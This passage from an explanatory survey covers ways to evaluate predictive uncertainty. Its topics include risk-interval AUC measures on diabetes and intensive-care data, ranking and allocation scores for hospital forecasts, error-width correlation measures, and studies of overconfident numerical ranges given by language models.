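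The upper limit shows how much room for improvement remains only if it is below 1, which requires the share of confidently wrong pairs to be greater than p. The random forest gets 7.5% of pairs confidently wrong, so its limit would be below 1 only if its intervals missed fewer than about 4% of true risks in each class. Wider intervals would miss less often, but they would also produce fewer confidently wrong pairs.

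Li and Engelhard also tested the limits on simulated patients with known true risks, for whom the best possible AUC was 0.764. With 1% miscoverage the limits were 0.574 and 0.903, and with 5% they were 0.459 and 0.992. The best possible AUC was always between the limits. The proof guarantees this when the miscoverage rates are known, but nobody knows those rates for real patients.

### Coverage that nobody can check

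One might hope for a method that guarantees the coverage without assumptions, as conformal prediction does for outcomes. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that such intervals for risks must be very wide. If a method's intervals contain the true risk at least 90% of the time for every possible population, they must also contain the patient's outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. (The proof assumes that no two patients have exactly the same features.)

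This is because we can't determine individual risks from outcomes alone, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. Everybody might have a 10% risk, or a tenth of patients might be certain to fall ill and the rest certain not to. An interval that is valid for both populations has to allow for risks of 0 and 1.

Barber also derives a minimum average length, which more data doesn't reduce. For 90% intervals, it is 0.5 if everyone's true risk is 10% and 0.9 if everyone's true risk is 50%. Most pairs of intervals this long would overlap, so any useful risk interval depends on assumptions about how risk varies with the patients' features.

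Outcomes can still support a weaker check. *PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for intervals that contain the event rate among patients whose predicted risk lies in the interval. For example, the interval from 10% to 15% passes if 12% of the patients with predicted risks in that range fall ill.

Intervals can pass and still miss many patients' true risks. In a simulation with 20 features and known true risks, Yang and colleagues' intervals averaged 0.11 in length and contained 79% of true risks. Fixed bins of width 0.02 represented each group's average risk almost as well but contained only 29% of individual risks. Split conformal intervals contained all of them but averaged 0.87 in length. If coverage were 79% for both positives and negatives, p would be about 0.37, and Li and Engelhard's upper limit would be below 1 only for a model that got more than 37% of pairs confidently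 wrong.

### The diabetes data

Li and Engelhard's first dataset records eight measurements for 768 women and whether each developed diabetes within five years. They trained five types of model on 230 of the women and tested them on the other 538. For each model they built 90% risk intervals in several ways. Bootstrap intervals come from 200 refits on resampled patients. Seed-ensemble intervals come from 50 refits on the same patients, changing only the random numbers used in training.

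The table gives the results for the four models with both kinds of interval. (The explainable boosting machine is a model that adds up a separate curve for each measurement.)

| Model | Intervals | Ordinary AUC | Correct (AUC_L) | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Bootstrap | 0.812 | 0.493 | 0.471 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | Seed ensemble | 0.810 | 0.728 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
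| Gradient boosting | Bootstrap | 0.826 | 0.305 | 0.685 | 0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | Seed ensemble | 0.824 | 0.566 | 0.385 | 0.049 |
| Neural network | Bootstrap | 0.828 | 0.437 | 0.541 | 0.022 |
| Neural network | Seed ensemble | 0.821 | 0.621 | 0.314 | 0.066 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Bootstrap | 0.830 | 0.265 | 0.728 | 0.007 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Seed ensemble | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.249 | 0.076 |

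The three-way split adds information to the ordinary AUC. For the explainable boosting machine with bootstrap intervals, the ordinary AUC is 0.830, which alone would imply that 17% of pairs are ranked wrongly. The split shows that fewer than 1% are confidently ranked wrongly and 73% are undecided.

But AUC_L depends far more on how the analyst builds the intervals than on how well the model ranks patients. For the explainable boosting machine, switching from the bootstrap to the seed ensemble raises AUC_L from 0.265 to 0.675, while the ordinary AUC barely changes. Of the 16 combinations of model and interval method that Li and Engelhard report, the random forest with seed-ensemble intervals has the highest AUC_L and the lowest ordinary AUC.

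The bootstrap shows how the predictions might change with a different sample of patients, while the seed ensemble shows how they change when training is repeated on the same sample. A random forest averages 200 trees, so repeating the training makes little difference and the seed ensemble's intervals are narrow. Repeating the training of a logistic regression doesn't change its predictions at all, so Li and Engelhard left out its seed ensemble. The intervals would have been single points, with an AUC_L of about 0.82, higher than any in the table.

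Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split bootstrap uncertainty into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to random seeds. In their tests on deep-learning tasks, the seeds accounted for more of it, so they consider seed ensembles a reasonable substitute for the full bootstrap. The diabetes results suggest that resampling contributes more, since seed-ensemble intervals overlap much less than bootstrap intervals for all four models. This is probably because the training set has only 230 women, so it matters a great deal which ones are in the sample.

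Both methods may also miss much of the uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured how much predictions really vary by training 200 networks on simulated data, with 10 random seeds for each of 20 separate datasets. An ensemble of 10 seeds captured only the variation due to training, and in further tests bootstrap ensembles also captured less than the total.

Neither method detects an error that all the refits share. In one region of the simulated data, the networks smoothed over a rapidly changing curve. Their predictions there were clearly wrong but close to one another, so the estimated uncertainty was low. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical work. Risk intervals built from them are probably too narrow, which raises AUC_L.

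### The intensive-care data

The second dataset comes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Li and Engelhard took 54,473 adult intensive care stays and used data from the first 24 hours of each to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They trained four models on 38,131 stays and tested them on the other 16,342, of which about 10.6% ended in death. The test stays give roughly 25 million pairs for each model. All the intervals are 90% bootstrap intervals from 300 refits.

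| Model | Ordinary AUC | AUC_L | AUC_U | Undecided | Wrong | Correct share of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.772 | **0.678** | 0.848 | 0.170 | 0.152 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | 0.814 | 0.637 | 0.925 | 0.288 | 0.075 | 0.895 |
| Gradient boosting | **0.835** | 0.567 | 0.962 | 0.395 | 0.038 | 0.937 |
| Neural network | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.985 | 0.581 | 0.015 | **0.964** |

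The last column is AUC_L divided by the share of decided pairs. Li and Engelhard proposed this measure in the first version of their paper and called it the uncertainty-aware AUC, or uAUC. It ranks the four models in the reverse of their order by AUC_L, and the model with the highest ordinary AUC ranks first on neither measure.

Logistic regression has the highest AUC_L although it ranks patients worst. It is the least flexible of the four models, so its predictions change little between refits and its intervals seldom overlap. The other models' higher AUCs show that it misses real patterns in the data, but every refit misses the same patterns, so its intervals don't reflect the error.

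Li and Engelhard recommend setting a cap on the share of confidently wrong pairs, then choosing the model with the highest AUC_L among those that stay within it.

| Cap on confidently wrong pairs | Models within the cap | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gradient boosting, neural network | Gradient boosting |
| 10% | Random forest, gradient boosting, neural network | Random forest |
| 15% | Random forest, gradient boosting, neural network | Random forest |

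The cap excludes logistic regression in all three cases, though at 15% by only 0.2 percentage points. Logistic regression would be the best choice with a cap of 16%, and the neural network would be with a cap of 3%. Each of the four models is therefore best under some cap, so the user has to decide how bad a confident error is before the rule can help.

Suppose a confidently correct pair earns 1 point, an undecided pair earns nothing and a confidently wrong pair loses c points. Logistic regression has the highest total if c is below about 0.5, the random forest if c is between 0.5 and 1.9, gradient boosting if c is between 1.9 and 7, and the neural network if c is above 7. Setting c = 1 ranks the models in the same order as counting each undecided pair as half a correct pair, which is how the ordinary AUC treats ties.

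### What the measures reward

The paper is recent, and no reply or independent test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. But some weaknesses follow from the definitions alone.

AUC_L cannot fall when each interval is replaced by a narrower one inside it. The lower ends are then at least as high and the upper ends at least as low, so every pair that was confidently correct remains so. A team that wanted the highest AUC_L would therefore do best to report no uncertainty. The interval score prevents this for intervals on outcomes by penalizing each miss, but nobody can observe whether an interval misses a true risk.

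Li and Engelhard's first version shows the effect on the diabetes data, using logistic regression with 300 bootstrap refits.

| Nominal level | AUC_L | Undecided | Wrong | uAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.749 | 0.142 | 0.109 | 0.87 |
| 70% | 0.700 | 0.214 | 0.086 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.607 | 0.337 | 0.056 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.559 | 0.398 | 0.044 | 0.93 |

The model and its refits are the same in every row, and only the level of the intervals changes. As the level rises, AUC_L falls and uAUC improves. Choosing a model by uAUC alone would be no better, because uAUC favours models that rank few pairs. A model that ranked only one pair out of 25 million, and ranked it correctly, would have a perfect uAUC of 1.

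Cheng and Hüllermeier warned in 2011 that a model can avoid every mistake by rejecting all predictions. They report two numbers together. Completeness is the share of pairs the model decides. Correctness is the gamma rank correlation, which is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number decided. It equals 2 × uAUC − 1, so uAUC is this older measure on a different scale.

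Cheng and Hüllermeier also vary how readily a model abstains and plot correctness against completeness. This would be a fairer way to compare the intensive-care models. At the 90% level, the neural network decides 42% of pairs and logistic regression decides 83%, so some of the difference in their uAUCs may come from the network deciding fewer pairs. Comparing the models at the same completeness would remove that effect and make the choice of nominal level less important.

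The first version also includes a proof that uAUC never falls as the nominal level rises. The proof assumes that intervals are symmetric around the predicted risk and widen with the level, and that pairs with a larger gap in predicted risk are more often in the right order. But it also in effect assumes that the gap needed to separate two patients is the same for every pair. If that gap varies, uAUC can fall as the level rises.

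Suppose there are four equally large groups of patients with correctly predicted risks of 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. At a low level, all the intervals are narrow, so every pair from different groups is decided and uAUC is 0.71. At a higher level, the intervals for the 30% and 70% groups widen to [0, 0.6] and [0.4, 1], perhaps because the training data contained few such patients, while those for the middle groups stay narrow. Now only pairs between the 45% and 55% groups are decided. These are the hardest to order, so uAUC falls to 0.60. A higher level therefore does not guarantee that the remaining decisions are more reliable, although they were in the diabetes data.

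### Abstaining on patients instead of pairs

A doctor can't act on an undecided pair, because she decides about one patient at a time and doesn't know in advance which patient will die. Li and Engelhard therefore also test a rule for individuals, the same as Gray and Ferson's. The model classes a patient as high-risk or low-risk only if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold, and otherwise abstains.

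These are the intensive-care results with a threshold of 20%.

| Model | Deaths flagged without abstaining | Survivors flagged without abstaining | Deaths undecided | Survivors undecided | Decided deaths flagged | Decided survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34.3% | 7.8% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| Random forest | 43.7% | 8.2% | 29.1% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 4.4% |
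| Gradient boosting | 49.9% | 9.3% | 45.3% | 18.6% | 46.3% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 48.5% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 28.3% | 43.8% | 1.6% |

Among patients who still get a decision, abstaining reduces false alarms for every model, but it also reduces the share of deaths flagged. The models abstain at least twice as often on patients who die as on patients who survive. The neural network has the fewest false alarms, but it abstains on 62% of deaths and flags 44% of the rest, so it flags only 17% of all deaths.

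With a lower threshold of 10.6%, the death rate in the training data, abstaining raises the share of deaths flagged among those where the model doesn't abstain, instead of lowering it. For the neural network, this share rises from 76% without abstaining to 82%. But the network abstains on 61% of deaths, so it flags only about a third of all deaths.

The results therefore depend on what happens to the undecided patients. For burn victims, Gray and Ferson suggest applying a high-risk label whenever any part of the interval is above the threshold, if the label only sends the patient to a major trauma centre. If it leads to a life-altering treatment that is preferable only to death, they suggest requiring the whole interval to be above the threshold.

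In the intensive-care data, if undecided patients are cautiously treated as high-risk, the neural network would flag about 79% of deaths and 29% of survivors at the 20% threshold. Ignoring the intervals and lowering the threshold to 10.6% flags 76% of deaths and 27% of survivors, so for this purpose the intervals add little beyond what a lower threshold achieves.

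## How is ordering judged when the outcome is a quantity?

A planner with forecasts of next week's admissions at ten hospitals may want to know which hospitals will be busiest, how to share a fixed number of nurses among them, or which forecasts she can rely on. All three questions are about order, but each needs its own measure. The AUC doesn't directly apply to any of them, because it requires a yes-or-no outcome and admissions are a count.

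### Ordering cases by size

Researchers often choose a threshold so that they can use the AUC anyway. With data from a liver disease trial, for example, they might test how well a blood marker separates patients who survived for four years from those who didn't. This treats a patient who died in the first week the same as one who died a week before four years, and another threshold might give a different AUC.

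Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, use every possible threshold instead.

1. List the distinct outcomes from lowest to highest.
2. For each outcome except the lowest, count the cases at or above it as positives and the rest as negatives, then draw the ROC curve and compute the AUC. Shown one after another, these curves form a "ROC movie".
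3. Average the curves, giving each threshold a weight proportional to its number of positives times its number of negatives. The result is the universal ROC curve.

The area under the universal ROC curve is the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA). It is also the weighted average of the separate AUCs:

CPA = w₁ × AUC₁ + w₂ × AUC₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose four hospitals, A to D, admit 12, 20, 35 and 60 patients, and the forecast medians were 15, 40, 30 and 50.

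| Threshold | Positives | Negatives | Correct pairs | AUC | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | B, C, D | A | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 35 or more | C, D | A, B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 60 or more | D | A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The CPA is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.9. Because of the weights, this equals the number of correct pairs in the table (9) divided by the total number of pairs (10). A pair of hospitals appears once for every threshold that separates them, so A and D count three times and B and C, the only pair in the wrong order, count once.

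The C index, a common measure in medicine, counts every pair once, which gives 5/6 = 0.83 here. The two measures can disagree about which forecaster is better. One forecaster might order the hospitals B, A, D, C from lowest to highest, and another B, C, A, D. Both get four of the six pairs right, so both have a C index of 0.67. But the first has a CPA of 0.8 and the second 0.7, because the second places A above C, when C's actual outcome is two ranks higher than A's.

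Gneiting and Walz prefer the CPA's weights because the order of two cases usually matters more if their outcomes are far apart. However, the weights depend on the outcomes' ranks, not their amounts. The CPA penalizes misordering A and B as much as misordering C and D, although A and B differ by 8 patients and C and D by 25.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the CPA equals the AUC. If no two outcomes are equal, it equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, the correlation between the ranks of the forecasts and those of the outcomes. In the example, ρ is 0.8. The C index is related to Kendall's rank correlation in the same way. So for continuous outcomes, the CPA gives the same information as Spearman's correlation, but on the same scale as the AUC.

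Forecasts can have small errors and still order outcomes poorly. Gneiting and Walz compared several models' three-day forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km above the ground. Near the equator, all the models had small errors but a low CPA. Temperatures there hardly change from day to day, so a forecast can't be far wrong even if it gives little idea of which days will be warmer.

They computed those CPAs separately for each place, then averaged them. If they had pooled all the places, a forecaster who knew only that the equator is warmer than the poles would have scored well. Similarly, anyone who knows the populations of the US states can roughly rank their hospital admissions. To test whether forecasts anticipate change, an analyst should therefore compare weeks within each state.

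### What a single number leaves out

The CPA requires one number per case, so an analyst with intervals has to choose a number to represent each forecast. Suppose one hospital has a forecast median of 50 and a 90% interval of [45, 55], and another has a median of 48 and a 90% interval of [20, 120]. The first hospital ranks higher by median, but the second ranks higher by the upper end of the interval. A planner could use the median to judge which hospital will probably be busier, or the upper end if overcrowding is the main worry.

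The CPA doesn't show how sure the forecaster is of the order. If all the intervals became ten times as wide around the same medians, the CPA of the medians would stay the same. Comparing whole intervals pair by pair, as the AUC for risk intervals does, would keep that information. This comparison would also be easier to check for quantities than for risks. If two intervals don't overlap, their outcomes can be in the wrong order only if at least one interval missed, and we can see whether an interval missed when the outcome is a quantity.

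### Sharing out a scarce resource

In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose an allocation score for planners who must divide a fixed supply among several places. It measures how much need would have gone unmet if the planner had relied on the forecasts.

The planner has K units and a forecast distribution of the need in each place. She chooses the allocation with the lowest expected unmet need, which gives every place the same forecast probability of running short. If one place had a 30% chance of running short and another had 10%, moving a small amount from the second to the first would reduce expected unmet need in the first by 0.3 per unit moved and increase it in the second by only 0.1. Each place should therefore receive the same quantile of its forecast, at the level that uses up all K units.

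If place i receives xᵢ and turns out to need yᵢ, then

allocation score = sum of max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, total need − K).

The second term is the unavoidable shortage. A lower score is better, and zero means that perfect foresight would not have met any more need.

Gerding and colleagues illustrate the score with two locations and exponential forecasts. If a forecast has scale σ, which is also its mean, the probability that need exceeds x is e^(−x/σ). These probabilities are equal when x/σ is equal, so the planner divides the supply in proportion to the scales. With scales of 1 and 4 and a supply of 5, the locations get 1 and 4 units. If they need 1 and 10, six units of need go unmet, but all six were unavoidable, so the score is 0. With a supply of 10 and the same needs, the locations get 2 and 8. The first location wastes one unit and the second is two short. Only one unit of that shortage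 was unavoidable, so the score is 1.

A forecaster who gives scales of 2 and 8 expects twice as much need everywhere but divides the supply the same way. The table compares these two forecasts with a third, for a supply of 10 and needs of 1 and 10. The WIS uses the median, the 50% interval and the 90% interval.

| | Scales 1 and 4 | Scales 2 and 8 | Scales 0.5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 0.9 and 9.1 |
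| Allocation score | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| WIS, first location | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| WIS, second location | 3.90 | 2.24 | 3.38 |
| Average WIS | 2.07 | **1.33** | 1.86 |

The WIS gives the first two forecasts different scores because the second location's need of 10 was much less surprising under a scale of 8. The third forecaster's means are half the actual needs but in the right proportion, so her allocation score is perfect.

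Which score is more useful depends on the planner's problem. If she can buy any number of beds at a fixed price, she can decide for each hospital separately. For example, if a bed costs 1 and a patient without one costs 20, she should buy enough beds to reach the 0.95 quantile of her forecast. Gerding and colleagues point out that averaging over many such prices leads to the WIS. If the supply is fixed, giving a bed to one hospital leaves one fewer for the others, so the relative sizes of the forecasts matter.

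The allocation score isn't pointwise, because the forecast for one location affects what the others receive. If the scales were 1 and 9 instead of 1 and 4, the first location would get one unit instead of two, although its own forecast is unchanged. The score is still proper, because a forecaster who reports her beliefs gives the planner the allocation she expects to work best, so no other report can have a better expected score. Subtracting the unavoidable shortage doesn't change this, because the shortage doesn't depend on the forecast. The AUC also depends on comparisons between cases, but Byrne showed that it is improper in general. The allocation score shows that a score can take account of relations between cases and still be proper. It isn't strictly proper, though, since a forecaster who believes the scales are 1 and 4 would get the same score by reporting 2 and 8.

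### Allocating beds in the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts of daily hospital admissions during the Omicron wave. They used 15 weekly rounds, from 22 November 2021 to 28 February 2022, each with forecasts for a day two weeks ahead in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. They imagined a planner with 15,000 units of a resource, such as beds, and assumed that each new patient needed one. This supply would have been more than enough before and after the wave but too little at its peak. For comparison, they also divided the supply in proportion to population alone.

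The table shows scores for 3 January 2022, near the peak, and averages over 13 weeks for some of the models that took part every week.

| Model | Allocation score, 3 January | Mean WIS, 3 January | Average allocation score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | **389** | 70 |
| CU-select | **669** | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | **67** |
| Hub baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
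| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | **91** | 1,473 | 155 |
| Division by population | 865 | none | 464 | none |

On 3 January, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were close to the outcomes in many states, but allocating resources based on them would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which worsened its WIS, but they reflected the states' relative needs better than any other model's.

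The two scores agreed better over the whole period. The rank correlation between the models' allocation scores and their WIS was about 0.33 on 3 January, and 0.83 over the whole period for the nine models with complete records. Even so, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns came first on the WIS but fourth on the allocation score. The Hub ensemble beat allocating in proportion to population, but no individual model did.

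These results depend on the size of the supply. If it is very small, almost any allocation gets fully used, and if it is very large, nearly every place has enough. Scores were highest when national admissions were close to 15,000, so a few weeks dominate the averages. When Gerding and colleagues averaged the scores for 3 January over supplies from 200 to 60,000, CU-select stayed first, but USC-SI_kJalpha fell from third to seventh.

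The teams also didn't know their forecasts would be scored this way. They submitted 23 quantiles, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. Gerding and colleagues note that applying the score after the fact is improper, and suggest that a hub announce it in advance and collect allocations from the teams. A real planner might also care about fairness between states, which the score leaves out.

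### Do wide intervals go with large errors?

Someone with too many predictions to check by hand will want to check the least reliable ones first. A chemist choosing which molecules to measure next has a similar problem. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* notes that, for such choices, how uncertain the predictions are relative to one another may matter more than whether their uncertainties are calibrated.

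The simplest test is the rank correlation between interval widths and absolute prediction errors. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) uses it to compare intervals for fast approximations of engineering models. Widths from the jackknife+ method had essentially no correlation with the errors. Full conformal prediction gave a positive correlation, but a smaller one than the bootstrap.

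A sparsification curve is another way to judge ordering. The analyst removes the prediction with the widest interval, then the next widest and so on, computing the average error of the remaining predictions at each step. She compares the result with an "oracle" curve, made by removing the predictions with the largest errors first. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines it with both curves divided by the average error of the full set, so that the units cancel.

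For example, four predictions have intervals 20, 14, 10 and 6 units wide, and their errors are 4, 6, 2 and 0.

| Predictions removed | Average error, widest removed first | Average error, largest errors removed first | Expected error, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One | 2.67 | 2 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The average gap between the first two curves is 0.17, and dividing by 3 gives an AUSE of 0.06. Random removal would give 0.5. The rank correlation is 0.8.

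Researchers disagree about whether rank correlation or the AUSE is better. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) recommends rank correlation, because a more accurate model can have a lower AUSE even if its uncertainty is no better at identifying errors. Dividing the AUSE by the average error mostly fixes this problem. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) instead divides by the area for a random order, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The example would score 0.11. By contrast, *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out that the AUSE penalises misplaced large errors more heavily, which rank correlation can't do. AUSE values from different papers are often not comparable, because definitions vary. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), on river flow, doesn't divide by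 the average error.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using rank correlation at all, because in their tests it approached zero as the sample grew. That result is suspicious because, in one simulation where the noise varied from zero to a maximum, they report a rank correlation of 0.03 for the true distribution, but working it out from their noise formula gives about 0.5. They probably made a mistake in the calculation.

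### Why good intervals can score badly

Neither measure has a fixed value that good intervals should reach. A wide interval means only that a large error is possible. Pernot writes that small uncertainties should go with small errors, but small errors can go with small or large uncertainties. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026), on a model that reconstructs 3D scenes, likewise argues that accurate but uncertain predictions shouldn't count against a model, although the AUSE, which it also reports, does penalize them.

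Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, show that the rank correlation can be low even when every stated uncertainty is exactly right. They drew random errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations. The rank correlation was 0.55 when the standard deviations ranged from near zero upwards, and 0.31 when the largest was only three times the smallest, a range they consider more realistic for chemical data.

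If the true noise is constant, the correlation should be zero, because the correct intervals all have the same width and chance alone determines which predictions have large errors. In a simulation of this kind by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, the true distribution had a nearly perfect calibration error of 0.0003. Its rank correlation was 0.008 and its AUSE was 0.59, about the same as for a random order. A model could get such a score because it fails to use helpful information or because no such information exists.

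A worse forecast can also get a better AUSE. In another of their simulations, each outcome was equally likely to lie close to either of two curves. One model averaged the curves and gave a wide distribution around the midpoint, where outcomes hardly ever fell. Its error was always about half the gap between the curves, so it could predict its own errors almost perfectly, and its AUSE was 0.007. The other model correctly predicted both curves but had an AUSE of 0.58. This second model had the lower calibration error, at 0.002 compared with 0.023 for the first.

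Rasmussen and colleagues suggest a better benchmark than a perfect correlation. The analyst draws simulated errors from the stated uncertainties, computes the rank correlation, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The average is the correlation the model should have if its uncertainties are right. The researchers tested nine random forests that predict how molecules divide between oil and water.

| Molecules in training set | Actual rank correlation | Expected rank correlation | Miscalibration area |
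|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 150,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The miscalibration area measures calibration over all predictions together, and zero is ideal. The model trained on 1,000 molecules had a perfect score, but its rank correlation was far below the expected value, which varied by only about 0.01 between simulations. When Rasmussen and colleagues grouped the predictions by stated uncertainty, the typical error rose only about half as fast as it should have. The stated uncertainties were therefore too small where they were lowest and too large where they were highest, and the two faults cancelled out in the miscalibration area.

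Pernot makes the same change to sparsification curves, replacing the oracle with a curve from simulated errors. The oracle depends only on the actual errors, so it can't show whether the stated uncertainties were right. Even his version doesn't work if all the uncertainties are equal, because they then give no order for removing cases.

### Grouping by error or by width

Some recent papers group the test cases instead of computing a correlation. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, sort them into ten groups by the size of the actual error. They then divide the average interval width in the group with the largest errors by the average width in the group with the smallest. For split conformal prediction this ratio is 1, because every interval has the same width. Their method, which builds each interval from past errors in similar situations,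 reached 2.30 for air pollution and 20.86 for solar radiation, while the best competing method reached 1.77 and 6.27.

The ratio for solar radiation is probably high partly because nights are easy to predict. The interval scores are stronger evidence because they penalise unnecessary width. With one of the two forecasting models, the new method scored 92 for air pollution, compared with 113 for split conformal prediction, and 26 for solar radiation, compared with 63.

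Jin and colleagues also report coverage for each error group. These figures are easy to misread because the groups depend on the outcomes, so even perfect 90% intervals don't have 90% coverage in every group. If the noise is constant, for example, the outcomes that fall outside perfect intervals are exactly the tenth of cases with the largest errors, so coverage is 0% in that group and 100% in the other nine.

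Analysts can avoid this by grouping cases by something they know in advance, such as the prediction or the interval width. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) compares interval widths across quarters of the predictions. On a dataset of concrete strengths, a method that calibrates each group separately gave intervals only 2.6% wider on average than those from split conformal prediction, but they were 27% narrower for the lowest quarter of predictions and 35% wider for the highest.

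Grouping predictions by interval width directly tests whether narrow intervals deserve more trust. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) tests AI models that estimate the width of sidewalks from photographs. Before any correction, their 90% intervals contained the measured width for only 37% to 46% of images. Among the quarter of images with the narrowest intervals, 77% to 90% of the intervals missed. Narrow intervals miss more easily, so this doesn't prove that the errors were larger for those images, but anyone who left them unchecked because their intervals were narrow would usually have accepted a wrong interval. *QuantSightBench* (2026) finds that language models tend to give wider intervals when their errors are larger, though some do so much more consistently than others.

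## What have interval scores found about language models?

Since 2025, researchers have asked language models for numerical ranges and scored them like forecasters' intervals. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-estimation questions from school science competitions. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. *QuantSightBench* tests forecasts of quantities in the news. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, gave models datasets and asked them to estimate the effect of one variable on another. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, asked how changes such as extra evening staff would affect a bank's call centre.

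| Study | Models | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 3 small commercial models | 99% | About 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 11 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| *QuantSightBench* | 11 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Leban and colleagues | 12 | 95% | 39% overall |
| Siddiqui and Perera | 10 | 80% | 80% to 100% for the leaders, often 11% to 50% for two others |

Coverage was well below the nominal level in every study except the last, where the leading models' intervals were, if anything, too wide. The studies' tasks and nominal levels differ too much for the table to show whether models are improving.

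### Ranges that hardly widen

Epstein and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 500 estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models had to give a lowest and a highest power of ten for each answer. These models are now old, but the study is useful because it has intervals at several confidence levels.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini. "Token probabilities" is a second method, which reads the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and collects the most probable answers until their probabilities add up to the nominal level.

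| Nominal level | Coverage, stated range | Score, stated range | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 27.9 | 85% | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 55.6 | 89% | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 237.6 | 90% | 191.0 |

Asking the model for 99% ranges instead of 90% ranges barely changed how often they contained the true value. The score got 8.5 times worse, mainly because the penalty for each unit of a miss rises tenfold, from 20 to 200.

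Using token probabilities raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 63% to 85% but made the score worse. One possible reason is that the most probable answers form roughly the shortest interval, while the score rewards the central one.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it used only a random slice of its probability distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval for the slice contains 0.9 × 65% = 58.5% of the whole distribution, and a 99% interval contains 64%. Coverage would therefore level off near 65%, which roughly matches the observed result.

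The theory implies that asking the same question many times and combining the answers would fix the problem. For 90% intervals, the lower ends would be spread evenly between the 0.0325 and 0.3825 quantiles of the whole distribution, depending on where each slice fell. The point 5% of the way along that range is 0.0325 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05, the quantile the evaluator wants. The same method works for the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove this for slices of any size but report no test of it on real models.

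### Forecasts on a logarithmic scale

*QuantSightBench* has 1,000 questions, such as how large the world's silver shortfall was in 2025 (117.6 million ounces) and how many deaths were confirmed in an Air India crash (260). All were resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering.

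With such different quantities, the ordinary interval score would depend almost entirely on the questions with the largest numbers. The benchmark therefore takes logarithms first, as epidemic forecasters do with the WIS. The log interval score for a range [l, u] and an outcome y is

ln(u/l) + (2/α) × ln(l/y) if y is below l

ln(u/l) + (2/α) × ln(y/u) if y is above u,

and just ln(u/l) if the range contains the outcome. It remains proper, and it depends only on ratios.

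The transformation can reverse the order of two models. Here are two invented ones, with 90% intervals.

| | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 10 | [8, 12] | [20, 30] |
| Second question | 1,000,000 | [500,000, 900,000] | [600,000, 1,500,000] |
| Average interval score | | 1,200,002 | **450,105** |
| Average log interval score | | **1.55** | 7.59 |

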